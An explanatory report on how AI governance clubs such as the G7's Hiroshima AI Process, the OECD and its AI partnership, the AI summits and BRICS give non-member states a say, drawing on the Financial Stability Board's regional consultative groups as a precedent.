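# Regional consultations and rotating advisory seats for non-member states in AI governance clubs

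## Clubs, non-members and the ways of giving outsiders a say

In international politics, a club is a group of states that chooses its own members and writes rules or guidance that it expects others to follow. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) is the best-known example, and since 2023 it has issued guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) through its Hiroshima AI Process. A non-member is a state that is affected by a club's output but has no standing right to take part in its decisions. Most states are non-members of most of the clubs that deal with AI.

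A club can give non-members a say without admitting them. It can hold a regional consultation, a recurring meeting at which it discusses its plans and drafts with the non-members of one region. It can create a rotating seat, a place in its meetings that passes from one state to another after a fixed term. Or it can offer a guest seat, a place by invitation for one meeting or a set period, without a member's rights.

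A club differs from a fully multilateral body in who controls admission. In *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, Keohane (2006) reserved the phrase "truly multilateral" for organisations open to every state that meets published criteria. AI governance has both kinds. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen AI bodies and texts by how they admit members. Four were open to any state, including a China-led organisation that was still a proposal, and three were regional. Another four, including the G7's process, screened entrants by shared values. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market democracies, screened them by capability. The researchers labelled the remaining three simply as clubs.

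### Why states use clubs

Keohane and Nye (2001), in *Between Centralization and Fragmentation*, gave the classic account of what they called the club model. From the 1944 Bretton Woods conference onwards, ministers from a fairly small number of fairly rich countries met separately on each subject. Trade ministers dominated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund, and central bankers met at the Bank for International Settlements. They bargained in secret and then told their parliaments what they had agreed.

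Secrecy helped ministers assemble packages in which each country gave way on something, because nobody outside the room knew enough to break a package up. When the US Congress broke one up after the Kennedy Round of trade talks in 1967, America's partners demanded a change in US procedure before they would bargain again, and Congress agreed to limit its own power to amend trade deals. Keohane and Nye judged the club model a great success for cooperation. Their account also suggests why clubs hesitate to give outsiders seats, since each guest is one more person who sees what each country conceded.

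Small numbers also make negotiation easier. With fewer parties there are fewer national interests to reconcile and fewer side-deals to strike, and negotiators behind closed doors have less reason to posture (Falkner 2015, *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*). In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Moisés Naím proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on the problem. For trade he put that number at about 20, because the G20 economies made up 85 percent of the world's output.

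Naím's rule seems to suit AI. Setting legitimacy aside, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) observed in *Global AI governance* that a few places hold most of the capacity to build and regulate AI, so a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to contain the main risks. But the existing clubs do not follow the rule. The G7 has few members, yet it holds only part of the relevant capability because it excludes China, which a group chosen purely by capability could hardly leave out.

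Keeping a group small does not guarantee agreement either. Falkner pointed to the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, where a handful of leaders salvaged a short political text after two weeks of failed talks among all the participating countries. They did so by leaving out the hardest question, who would bear the cost of cutting emissions. The early GATT did better because its members stood to gain from the deals they made. On AI, Roberts and colleagues found that even the like-minded G7 governments disagreed about what kind of international instrument to write, which limited their agreements to general principles.

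### How a club's rules reach states that did not write them

Almost nothing that AI clubs have written legally binds non-members, but it can still affect them, most familiarly through the market. A company that changes its product to satisfy one large market will often sell the changed product everywhere. When European Union law prompts the change, this is called the Brussels effect. (The EU has its own legislature, so it is more than a club, but the mechanism is the same.) Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that this effect pushes countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America towards frameworks that overlook their own priorities. The G7's guidance can also reach non-members through companies. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, note that leading AI developers agreed to report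 under the G7's voluntary code. A ministry in Lusaka that buys a model from one of those developers also gets any changes the code led the developer to make.

Governments also copy texts. OECD members adopted their AI principles in 2019, and the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, then committed to principles drawn from the OECD's. Governments and industries can adopt technical standards in a similar way. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that the AI standards of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization are voluntary until a legislature writes one into law or an industry comes to treat it as normal practice. Copying from a text doesn't require accepting all of it, though. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some of the language of the EU's AI Act, but according to Okolo and Raji it sorts risks by its own scheme, with separate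 headings for environmental harm and threats to African values.

Conditions on access affect non-members more directly. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition formed in December 2025 to cover chips, computing power and critical minerals, makes membership depend on geopolitical alignment, according to *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026). In June 2026 the G7 summit discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American AI models, The Next Web (2026) reported. A state can reject such terms and use China's cheap or free models instead, but the terms still affect it.

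### How many states stand outside

The figure that writers on AI governance usually quote comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted the states that were party to each. It found 118 states in none of them and seven states in all of them. The initiatives were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
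- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a body that 15 founding members launched in 2020 (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

The seven states that had joined every initiative are the members of the G7, which was the only possible result because the list included a G7 ministers' statement. The number that had joined none, 118, is more informative. These states are unevenly distributed across regions: 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the UN's Western European and Others group. Another 21 states had joined just one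 initiative.

The body counted a state as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text, and membership of the European Union or African Union was not enough on its own. It left out UN texts, including the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in 2021. The 118 were therefore absent from the selective texts, but not from every international text on AI.

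The body warned that its analysis would probably be out of date within months, and in one respect it is. By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration of that month's AI summit in New Delhi, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The signatories in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) include Nepal, Myanmar, Tanzania and Sri Lanka, none of which belongs to the G20 or the OECD. Only 75 states had been in any of the original seven initiatives, and 118 had been in none. If the EU and a UN agricultural fund, which The Pioneer named, were the only organisations among the 91, then 89 states signed, and at least 14 of them came from the 118. Adding New Delhi to the sample would then leave at most 104 states outside every initiative.

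That is a change in signatures, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) described the text as a set of voluntary principles. It is harder to count the countries that shape the texts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credited India and the African Union with actively shaping the 2025 Paris summit, but still put the number of countries without a meaningful voice at over 100. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) still cited the 2024 count, rounded to a hundred. Chesterman had been the advisory body's principal researcher.

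### Two objections and a reply

Complaints that such clubs are unfair predate AI. Keohane and Nye wrote that many leaders of developing countries resented having to live under rules that rich countries had drawn up without them. After the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, India's commerce minister protested that only about thirty countries had taken part in the consultations that mattered, and that some of the others could not even get into the building. Yet these governments wanted to be inside the club with more power, not to break it up, and seats and consultations can at least partly meet that demand.

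The complaint rests on the principle that people governed by a rule should have some part in making it. One reply is that club guidance on AI is voluntary, and that every large country's domestic laws also affect foreigners who have no vote there. This reply is fair when a state can ignore the guidance without consequences, but it weakens as the consequences grow, and it is weakest where a club controls access to chips or models. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI offered a more concrete sign of imbalance than signatures: subjects that some regions care about most, such as access to computing power and the use of AI in armed conflict, hardly appear on the agendas of the major initiatives.

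Institutions can also earn acceptance through results. Keohane and Nye distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from procedures and accountability, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from effectiveness. They thought the World Trade Organization could rely on its record of freeing trade. AI clubs have fewer results to rely on. Roberts and colleagues found in 2024 that voluntary initiatives had struggled to deal with AI's harms and that the Global Partnership on AI had made little progress towards meaningful agreements.

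Another objection is that rules are ineffective where outsiders do not apply them. According to Roberts and colleagues, states that had no part in drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and pressed for a more representative UN process instead. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which proposes splitting the AI summits into two tracks, similarly warns that China and others might feel excluded and stop engaging if the summits relied heavily on a network of AI safety institutes that China has not joined.

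The strength of this argument depends on where one thinks the danger lies. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted in a footnote that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems get more expensive. Someone who worries mainly about the most advanced systems can reasonably think that a handful of governments is enough, and that most of the 118 make little difference to safety. But if a club's members worry about what happens once last year's capabilities are cheap everywhere, they have to care whether a hundred other governments apply the rules, which gives them a selfish reason to listen to those governments.

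Defenders of clubs reply that wider membership slows or weakens agreement. The climate talks that Falkner reviewed gave a voice to many governments with no interest in a workable compromise, and critics blamed this for lowest-common-denominator results. Every G20 member supports the principle of fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues wrote that applying it to facial recognition involves banning the technology in the EU, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. Both approaches are consistent with the principle's wording. Universal adoption also does not guarantee use. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with the agency on its policy tools. The advisory body itself accepted that selectivity was understandable at an early stage.

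Naím conceded that excluded countries would call his approach undemocratic, and proposed letting them join later if they accepted the rules the first group had agreed. The GATT grew this way, from 23 founders to a trade organisation of 161 members by 2015. Late entry does much more to extend the rules to new countries than to give those countries a say in them, since the rules are already written when they join.

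The reply is strongest as an argument against giving everyone a veto. A club that lets any one of forty governments block a text may end up with no text, while asking all forty for written comments takes some weeks.

### Four levels of say

A non-member can hold any of four positions, and they differ a good deal in what they are worth.

At the lowest level of participation, the club informs non-members of what it plans or has decided and expects no answer. A landlord informs tenants in this way by posting a notice in the lobby that the boiler will be replaced on Monday.

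A club consults non-members when it asks for their views while the text can still change, and then decides without them. A town council does the same when it invites residents to comment on a proposed bus route before the councillors vote. If the council has already decided on the route, it is only informing residents, even if it calls the meeting a consultation.

A non-member that has a seat but no power to block can speak while members settle the text, but members can adopt it over the non-member's objection. A student representative who may speak on every item at a school board but has no vote is in this position, as is someone whose one vote a majority can override. The Global Partnership on AI gives its observers this kind of seat. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, companies, trade unions and other international organisations join the discussions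 at its plenary without decision-making power.

The highest level is a seat with the power to block any decision. Many clubs give every full participant this power by working by consensus, which means a text passes only if nobody entitled to object does so.

Regional consultations normally offer the second level. Rotating and guest seats offer the third or, much more rarely, the fourth. None of the levels is the same as influence, which means a change in the club's agenda, text or practice that would not have happened without the non-member's action. A resident's letter can get a bus stop moved, while a school board can ignore its student representative for years. Even the power to block a decision does not guarantee a part in drafting it. The countries that India's minister said were shut out in Seattle belonged to an organisation that decides by consensus, so on paper they could stop a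 deal, but they had no place in the smaller meetings where others were trying to write one.

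## What AI clubs offer non-members today

Most AI clubs bring outsiders in after the text is finished. A few offer more. Six countries outside the OECD help run an OECD partnership on AI, Kenya belongs to a network of government testing institutes, and India set the agenda of a world summit by hosting it. Comparing these offers requires knowing which outsiders the club heard, at what stage, and whether they could still change anything.

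### The G7's Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency. On 30 October, G7 leaders endorsed two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI, eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. The same day, they told their ministers to consult governments, academics, civil society and companies, "not only those in the G7 but also in the economies beyond" (G7, 2023). Ministers had two months to consult and finish a wider policy framework, and the texts for developers were already public. The framework that ministers agreed in December kept the eleven principles and added a twelfth, on responsible use.

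*Advancing the G7's Relationship with Africa through AI* (2024), an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, praised the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process but named inclusiveness as one of the group's biggest challenges for the following year. It advised G7 officials to visit Addis Ababa, where the African Union was finishing its own AI strategy, and to bring the Union into the Hiroshima talks. Officials who worked on the EU's AI Act, the US executive order on AI and Japan's guidelines told CSIS privately that the G7 discussions had helped them with their rules at home, a benefit that governments receiving only the published code do not get.

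In May 2024, after the G7 had settled the principles and the code, Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the EU, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the total was 66.

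That total overstates how many outsiders the group has reached, because it includes the G7 countries. Without those seven and the EU, 58 members remain. Of these, 24 are EU states, which the EU already represents at G7 meetings. That leaves 34 governments with no such link to the G7, assuming no member left after October 2025. The October list had only three African members (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria) and did not include China, Brazil or South Africa.

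The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group describes its meetings as a way to exchange information, and members do not negotiate there. A companion body of companies and international organisations exists partly to help member governments understand and implement the G7's texts, so help goes mainly from the G7 to other members.

The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that 34 of the 66 members attended and that Brazil sent an observer. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches. On the second day, participants split into four rooms and talked for about three hours, with a Singaporean official among the moderators. Participants had a real chance to speak, but they had no G7 text to amend.

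The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's Action Plan (2026) lists projects that members and partner organisations will carry out voluntarily over the following year. Most are seminars, training courses and websites, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic lead many of them. Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore are the only governments that lead any. A South Korean preparatory school co-leads the study of how different governance frameworks fit together. The plan does not oblige governments to apply the Hiroshima Process code of conduct or give them a way to change it.

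Two of the projects could still matter to non-members. Singapore and Japan plan to extend a comparison between the G7's code and the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. If the G7 came to treat the two as equivalent, a company in Jakarta could satisfy both by following its own region's guide. Thailand plans a workshop where officials will test a prototype of an OECD policy toolkit and collect Southeast Asian views. This is close to a regional consultation, and the toolkit can still change. But the stated purpose of collecting those views is to align the toolkit with the Hiroshima process and the OECD's principles, so the principles are not up for discussion.

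### Did the Friends Group shape the 2026 revision?

The reporting framework is the one part of the Hiroshima package that the G7 has revised since the Friends Group began. It is an OECD-run questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. Nineteen organisations filed the first reports in 2025. A second version of the framework followed in 2026, and it is the best available test of whether membership in the Friends Group brings influence.

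There is little evidence of influence. At the Tokyo meeting the OECD announced a pilot of the revised framework, so members learned of the revision when a draft already existed. They could presumably comment on the pilot, but so could companies. Takemi gives the fullest account of what happened next in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, which credits feedback on the pilot and "stakeholder input" for the final version and says that the changes made reporting easier for smaller firms. Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, presents the process as a success and describes the Tokyo meeting in some detail, but does not trace any change to a Friends Group government. A member may have made a useful suggestion that nobody recorded, but the definition of influence used here requires a change that someone can point to.

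Takemi defends the process on different grounds, arguing that repeated meetings and questionnaires gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. This may well be true, and a small ministry might value those benefits more than a chance to edit a code. The G7 also calls its principles and code living documents, so Friends Group states could take part in a future revision from the start.

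### Guests at the Évian summit

The G7 gives a few governments something closer to a seat. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* explains that each year's presidency decides which other countries to invite to the leaders' summit. The guest list therefore changes with the host. In 2019, France invited India, Egypt, South Africa and Rwanda, among others. In 2025, Canada invited India, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and several more. When France hosted again in 2026, the guest countries included Kenya but not South Africa.

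The 2026 G7 summit took place in Évian from 15 to 17 June. The G7 Research Group's *Participants* (2026), from a University of Toronto group that archives G7 documents, lists the guests as five "partner countries" (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) and three "invited countries" (Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates).

The partner countries arrived late in the programme. France's G7 Presidency (2026) scheduled their welcome for 2:30 p.m. on the second day, followed by a session on international partnerships and a dinner. The next morning they joined a session on economic growth, and then a working lunch on AI. News On AIR (2026), India's public radio news service, confirmed that they attended the lunch with the G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies.

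The lunch could last at most two hours before the summit closed. If both EU presidents and all five partner leaders attended, there were fourteen leaders including those of the G7, and *Évian 2026* (2026), by the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, lists another eleven people from companies. Divided equally, two hours would give each person less than five minutes. Modi (2026), India's prime minister, wrote afterwards that he had asked for all democratic countries to have access to the most advanced models so that they can protect their critical infrastructure.

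Such a lunch rarely changes a text, because officials have usually written it beforehand. Whether the guests took part in the preparation matters more, and France maintains that they did. The French Foreign Ministry said the five partners had contributed to preparatory discussions since the beginning of the year. President Emmanuel Macron said at the closing press conference that the "G7+", meaning the members and these partners, had coordinated the work from start to finish, according to a transcript published by the G7 Research Group. The Policy Center for the New South writes that France brought some partners into the meetings of sherpas, the personal representatives who negotiate a summit's texts for their leaders.

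If that is right, the five partners had a better position at Évian than any Friends Group member has had in the Hiroshima process. But two of those three accounts come from the host, which had every reason to stress its summit's openness, and none of them identifies a sentence on AI that a partner added or removed. Focus 2030's *G7 France 2026* (2026) describes the texts published during the summit as reflecting the priorities of G7 members and "some invited partner countries". Those texts covered subjects such as development, critical minerals and children's safety online. Modi's request on access was still under discussion when the summit ended.

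The follow-up on AI also stayed mostly with the members. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on common standards for assessing AI models and passed work on cybersecurity to the G7's cyber expert group and other existing G7 groups. Summit guests don't automatically get a place in those groups.

Companies did comparatively well. Behram (2026) found the invitations more revealing than the headlines, and singled out the United Arab Emirates and the AI executives as the guests who showed where the G7's priorities were moving. Bitter notes that the lunch included a company from every G7 country and one from India. Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea had leaders present but no company. The summit created no formal arrangement for guest countries or companies, as the Policy Center for the New South points out,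 so none of them has a right to return. The United States holds the G7 presidency in 2027 and can choose its own guests.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

The guests at Évian wanted access to models at least as much as a say over texts. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, the two most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everybody. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in computer code, so a bank or power company without it might face attackers who had a similar tool.

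At the summit's opening dinner, delegates and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) relied on three unnamed diplomatic sources, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders' joint statement on 17 June promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but they were still discussing the scheme that day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) called the scheme a compromise between American restrictions and European demands. Macron expected progress within weeks.

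Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, so partners no longer needed the planned exemption from them. Anthropic resumed a programme that it had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

The phrase "trusted partner" remained in use but came to mean a company. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of "trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration completed a framework for such releases in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American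 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later described membership of the programme as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. These accounts do not mention the exemption for friendly states that diplomats had discussed over dinner.

Foreign governments that wanted access to models negotiated for it separately. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic had agreed in principle in June. OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

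Even Britain, a G7 member with its own AI Security Institute, did not have secure access to new models. The US government had asked developers not to give the institute models before release and withdrew that request only in October, according to a British newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days after the British newspaper's report, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

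These states had seats at the Évian summit, but access depended on the US government and on two or three companies. Even full G7 members had no vote on it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, made this complaint to Axios two weeks after the summit. He wanted partners to be part of the process so that all of them applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

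The summit's work on assessing models has continued elsewhere. In November 2026, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cited the Hiroshima process and the Évian meeting as groundwork and announced a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD treats non-members differently depending on whether they want to adhere to its AI principles or join its partnership. Only the 38 member countries and the EU sit on the OECD council, which adopted the principles and revised them in 2024. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and other non-members have adhered to the principles, which means accepting the text as the council wrote it. A non-member that disagrees with a principle can stay out, but it can't hold up the council's decision.

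The Global Partnership on AI gives states outside the rich world a stronger formal position than most AI clubs do. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, and the combined body had 44 member countries. Six of them were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. These six have the same standing as the OECD countries and share in decisions about the partnership's work.

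However, the partnership mostly produces projects, tools and research, while the council controls the principles. A Senegalese official can help choose what the partnership studies next year, and a good study might later persuade the council to revise the principles, but Senegal takes no part in the council's votes. Such seats also help few countries, since Senegal was the only African member at the time of the merger.

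### The AI summits

The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, brought together 28 countries and the EU. At each summit the host chooses whom to invite, leads the drafting of a declaration and asks the others to sign. Delegations can propose changes beforehand, but none of them can block the declaration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign at Paris in February 2025, and that 58 countries adopted the text without them. Since those refusals did not block the text, a refusal by Laos would not either.

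Hosting a summit gives a state far more power than attending one. India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it changed the agenda when it hosted the AI summit in February 2026. Earlier summits had spent much of their time on the dangers of the most advanced models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) describes how Modi built the New Delhi summit around fair access, climate resilience and inclusive growth. The resulting declaration, which both China and the United States signed, emphasised sovereignty, wider access to AI resources and locally useful innovation.

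This is the clearest case of a state outside the G7 gaining influence through an AI club. Britain or South Korea probably wouldn't have chosen that agenda. India's influence had limits, though. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) criticize the declaration for having no way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary promises. Ninety governments may be easier to win over when agreeing commits them to so little. And someone who thinks loss of control over advanced AI is the main danger may see the change of subject as a loss, however fairly it came about.

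The influence may not last, either. The summits have no secretariat and no settled way to choose a host. Switzerland's turn in 2027 was confirmed only at New Delhi, and in April 2026 the United Arab Emirates' plan to host in 2028 was still unconfirmed. Hickok and colleagues doubt that the priorities of poorer countries will stay on the agenda once the meeting returns to Europe. Their evidence mostly concerns civil society groups, which India admitted in large numbers but kept out of the decisions. Governments have better access than these groups, but a small foreign ministry still finds it hard to prepare for a meeting whose host, agenda and procedure change every year.

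### The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these bodies to compare methods and run tests together. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. (The network has since renamed itself and now speaks of measurement and evaluation instead of safety.)

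Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not a rich country. It is a full member and takes part in the joint work, even though it had no testing institute like Britain's when it joined. In 2025 the network tested how well models' safeguards hold up in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya's membership may explain why Kiswahili was included, and the testing is a more practical gain for Kenyan users than a line in a declaration. But the test also covered Telugu and Farsi, which are not national languages in any member country, so a language could be included without a member government to ask for it.

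Membership does not give a state access to the models. Britain's institute is among the best-equipped in the world, but its early access to models still depended on what the US government told American companies, and Kenya has much less to bargain with than Britain.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, gives more outsiders a role, though a more modest one. Independent scientists led by Yoshua Bengio write the report, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. For the January 2025 edition, thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. The thirty countries were the 28 from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand, and they included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and China.

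The panel members are consulted on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with their comments. Governments can readily accept this because the report makes no policy recommendations and nobody has to comply with it. A nominee from Rwanda who pointed out missing evidence on African labour markets might well get it included, but could not use the report to ask for cheaper computing power.

### BRICS and its partners

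BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed and have since enlarged, often criticises Western clubs for excluding the developing world, but its own arrangement for outsiders is similar. In 2024 it created the status of partner country, below full membership, and by mid-2025 ten states held it: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners may attend summits and foreign ministers' meetings, join other meetings if all the members agree, and endorse declarations after the members have adopted them.

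In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS member states issued a statement calling for the UN to take the central role in AI governance. Partner countries could speak at the summit, but officials have normally settled the wording of such statements before leaders meet. BRICS partners do have an advantage over the G7's guests, because they have a standing invitation that does not depend on who hosts.

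Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam are both members of the Hiroshima Friends Group and BRICS partners. They have not had to choose between the two groups, and may see little reason to, since neither requires much of them or gives them much say in decisions. Some of these states also have more open alternatives, such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

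### Where each club stands

The table places each arrangement on one of the four levels of say. For states that are full members of a body, such as Kenya and Senegal, it shows what membership lets them do.

| Club or arrangement | Which outsiders | At what stage | Level of say |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 principles and code | Economies beyond the G7, on the leaders' instruction | After the main texts were public | Informed; consulted at most on the later framework |
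| Hiroshima Friends Group | 58 countries outside the G7 | After the texts were fixed | Informed; consulted at most on the reporting pilot |
| G7 summit at Évian | Five partner countries | From early 2026, by France's account; otherwise at the summit | Seat without a block if France is right; otherwise consulted |
| US "trusted partners" scheme | Companies; no known place for states | Not applicable | None for states |
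| OECD AI principles | Countries that adhere | After adoption | Informed |
| Global Partnership on AI | Six countries outside the OECD | Throughout, but only on the partnership's own work | Seat with a share in decisions; none on the OECD's principles |
| AI summits | Countries the host invites | While the host drafts | Seat without a block; the host sets the agenda |
| Safety institute network | Kenya | Throughout the joint tests | Seat with a share in the work; no right to models |
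| International AI Safety Report | Experts from 30 countries | While the writers draft | Consulted |
| BRICS | Ten partner countries | Mostly after officials have settled the text | Informed; a seat without a block when members agree |

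## Running a regional consultation

None of the AI clubs described so far holds a regular regional consultation, and the fullest precedent comes from finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a club of central banks, financial regulators and finance ministries from 24 countries and jurisdictions, together with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). It develops standards meant to keep the financial system stable, and its members decide who else may join. Since 2011 it has also met about 70 outside jurisdictions in six regional consultative groups. (The word "jurisdiction" covers territories with their own financial regulators, such as Bermuda, as well as countries.)

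The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, also held regional meetings with non-members. G7 finance officials created the forum in 1999, and it promoted twelve financial standards worldwide. Lombardi (2011) pointed out in *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* that the forum had a legitimacy problem from early on because it excluded the countries that were supposed to change their practices. Despite the regional meetings, it still had no member from Africa or Latin America in 2007. The financial crisis led the G20 to widen the membership. In November 2008 G20 leaders backed the forum's leading role in reform on condition that it admit more emerging economies, and in April 2009 they replaced it with the FSB, which included the whole G20.

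Most countries remained outside the new body too. The FSB announced its regional groups in November 2010, and *Financial Stability Board Proposes To Establish Regional Consultative Groups* (Mondo Visione, 2010) gives its two reasons. Firms can move their business to wherever the rules are laxest, so the FSB needed countries outside its membership to apply its standards. Global standards also have to suit different legal systems and levels of expertise, which the FSB could learn about only by asking. The groups were therefore meant from the start both to get non-members to comply and to hear their views.

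### Who takes part

Each group consists of the FSB members in one region and the non-members the FSB has invited. The numbers below come from comparing the current lists in the FSB's *Regional Consultative Groups (RCGs)* with the membership annexed to the FSB's *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012). The last column also draws on the FSB's *RCG Co-Chairs*, which lists everyone who chaired a group up to 2025.

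| Group | FSB members | Non-members | Who has held the members' chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 5 | 17 | All five members |
| Asia | 8 | 9 | Five of the eight |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 1 | 5 | Russia throughout |
| Europe | 7 | 17 | Six of the seven |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2 | 11 | Saudi Arabia and Türkiye in turn |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 10 | South Africa throughout |

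The African group also includes two regional central banks, which together serve fourteen more countries. Even so, about 80 UN member states, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Ecuador, have neither their own authority nor a shared central bank in any group. Under its charter, the FSB should also reach out to these countries, but they have no regular meeting to attend.

The membership lists change over time. Romania attended the European group as an observer in 2017, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB RCG for Europe discusses regional financial developments* (2017). It is now a member. Ukraine chaired the former Soviet group on behalf of its non-members from 2011 to 2013 and now sits in the European group.

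The FSB asks for central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies, the immediate deputies of either, and deputy finance ministers. These officials can usually commit their institutions without seeking further approval. The mix of institutions is also useful, because few other regional bodies bring together bank supervisors, market regulators and finance ministries. An AI club would have to consider which institutions to include, since many countries split responsibility for AI between a digital ministry, a data regulator and a security agency, and any one of them may know little about what the others want.

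The FSB expects countries in its regional groups to implement international financial standards, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, and undergo periodic assessments, including those run by the IMF and the World Bank. Its members make similar commitments. A regulator in Accra therefore takes on much the same work as one in Paris but, unlike the Paris regulator, cannot block the next standard. The commitments are not legally binding on either regulator, which makes the arrangement somewhat less unfair.

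### How a view reaches the people who decide

Each group has two chairs. The region's FSB members choose one and its non-members choose the other. In 2017, for example, the non-members of the Middle East and North Africa group appointed the governor of Qatar's central bank, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Regional Consultative Group for the MENA discusses regional vulnerabilities* (2017). Chairs serve renewable two-year terms, and Armenia's central bank has supplied the non-members' chair in the former Soviet group since 2017.

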